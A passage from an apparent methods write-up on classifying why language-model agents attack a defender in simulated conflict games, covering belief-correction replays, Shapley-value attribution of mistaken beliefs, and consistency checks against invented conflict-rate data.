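| Both | Correcting both beliefs; correcting either one alone has the same result, whether the attack stops or continues | Both beliefs are false |
| Conflict without misreading | Neither correction, nor the two together | Attacking is the better choice given the defender's true conduct |
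| Learning artefact | Switching exploration off, or no change of posture | The attack also follows a placebo, or does not pay given the defender's true conduct |

Learning artefacts should come out first, using the controls described earlier.

The "both" row covers two situations, which the worked example's payoffs can illustrate. Suppose an opponent wrongly believes that the defender strikes with probability 0.3 and resists with probability 0.1. If the opponent has *g* = 1.5 and *l* = 4, it is both greedy and easily frightened, so either mistake is enough to make it attack, and correcting only one changes nothing. If it has *g* = 1 and *l* = 0.5, it attacks only because it makes both mistakes, so correcting either one stops it. An experimenter who corrected one belief at a time would conclude that neither mistake mattered in the first case and that each was fully responsible in the second.

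Shah's method uses the *Shapley value*, which averages the effect of correcting a belief over every possible order of corrections. It gives each mistake half the responsibility in both cases. With two beliefs, the calculation needs only four sets of replays: no correction, each correction alone, and both.

Some conflicts will not fit any row. A security-seeking language model might attack under every posture but stop once it learns that the defender is harmless. The model has misjudged the defender, but no defensive move misled it, so the conflict is not a spiral failure in the sense used here. The experimenter should report such cases separately.

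The replay results should also agree with the conflict rates. In the invented data, firmness adds 40 conflicts per 100 runs with security-seeking opponents. If the replay procedure classifies all 60 conflicts in that cell as spiral failures, either firmness also prevented some conflicts or the procedure counts too many as spiral failures. Running the same procedure on scripted opponents with a planted cause can show which is more likely.
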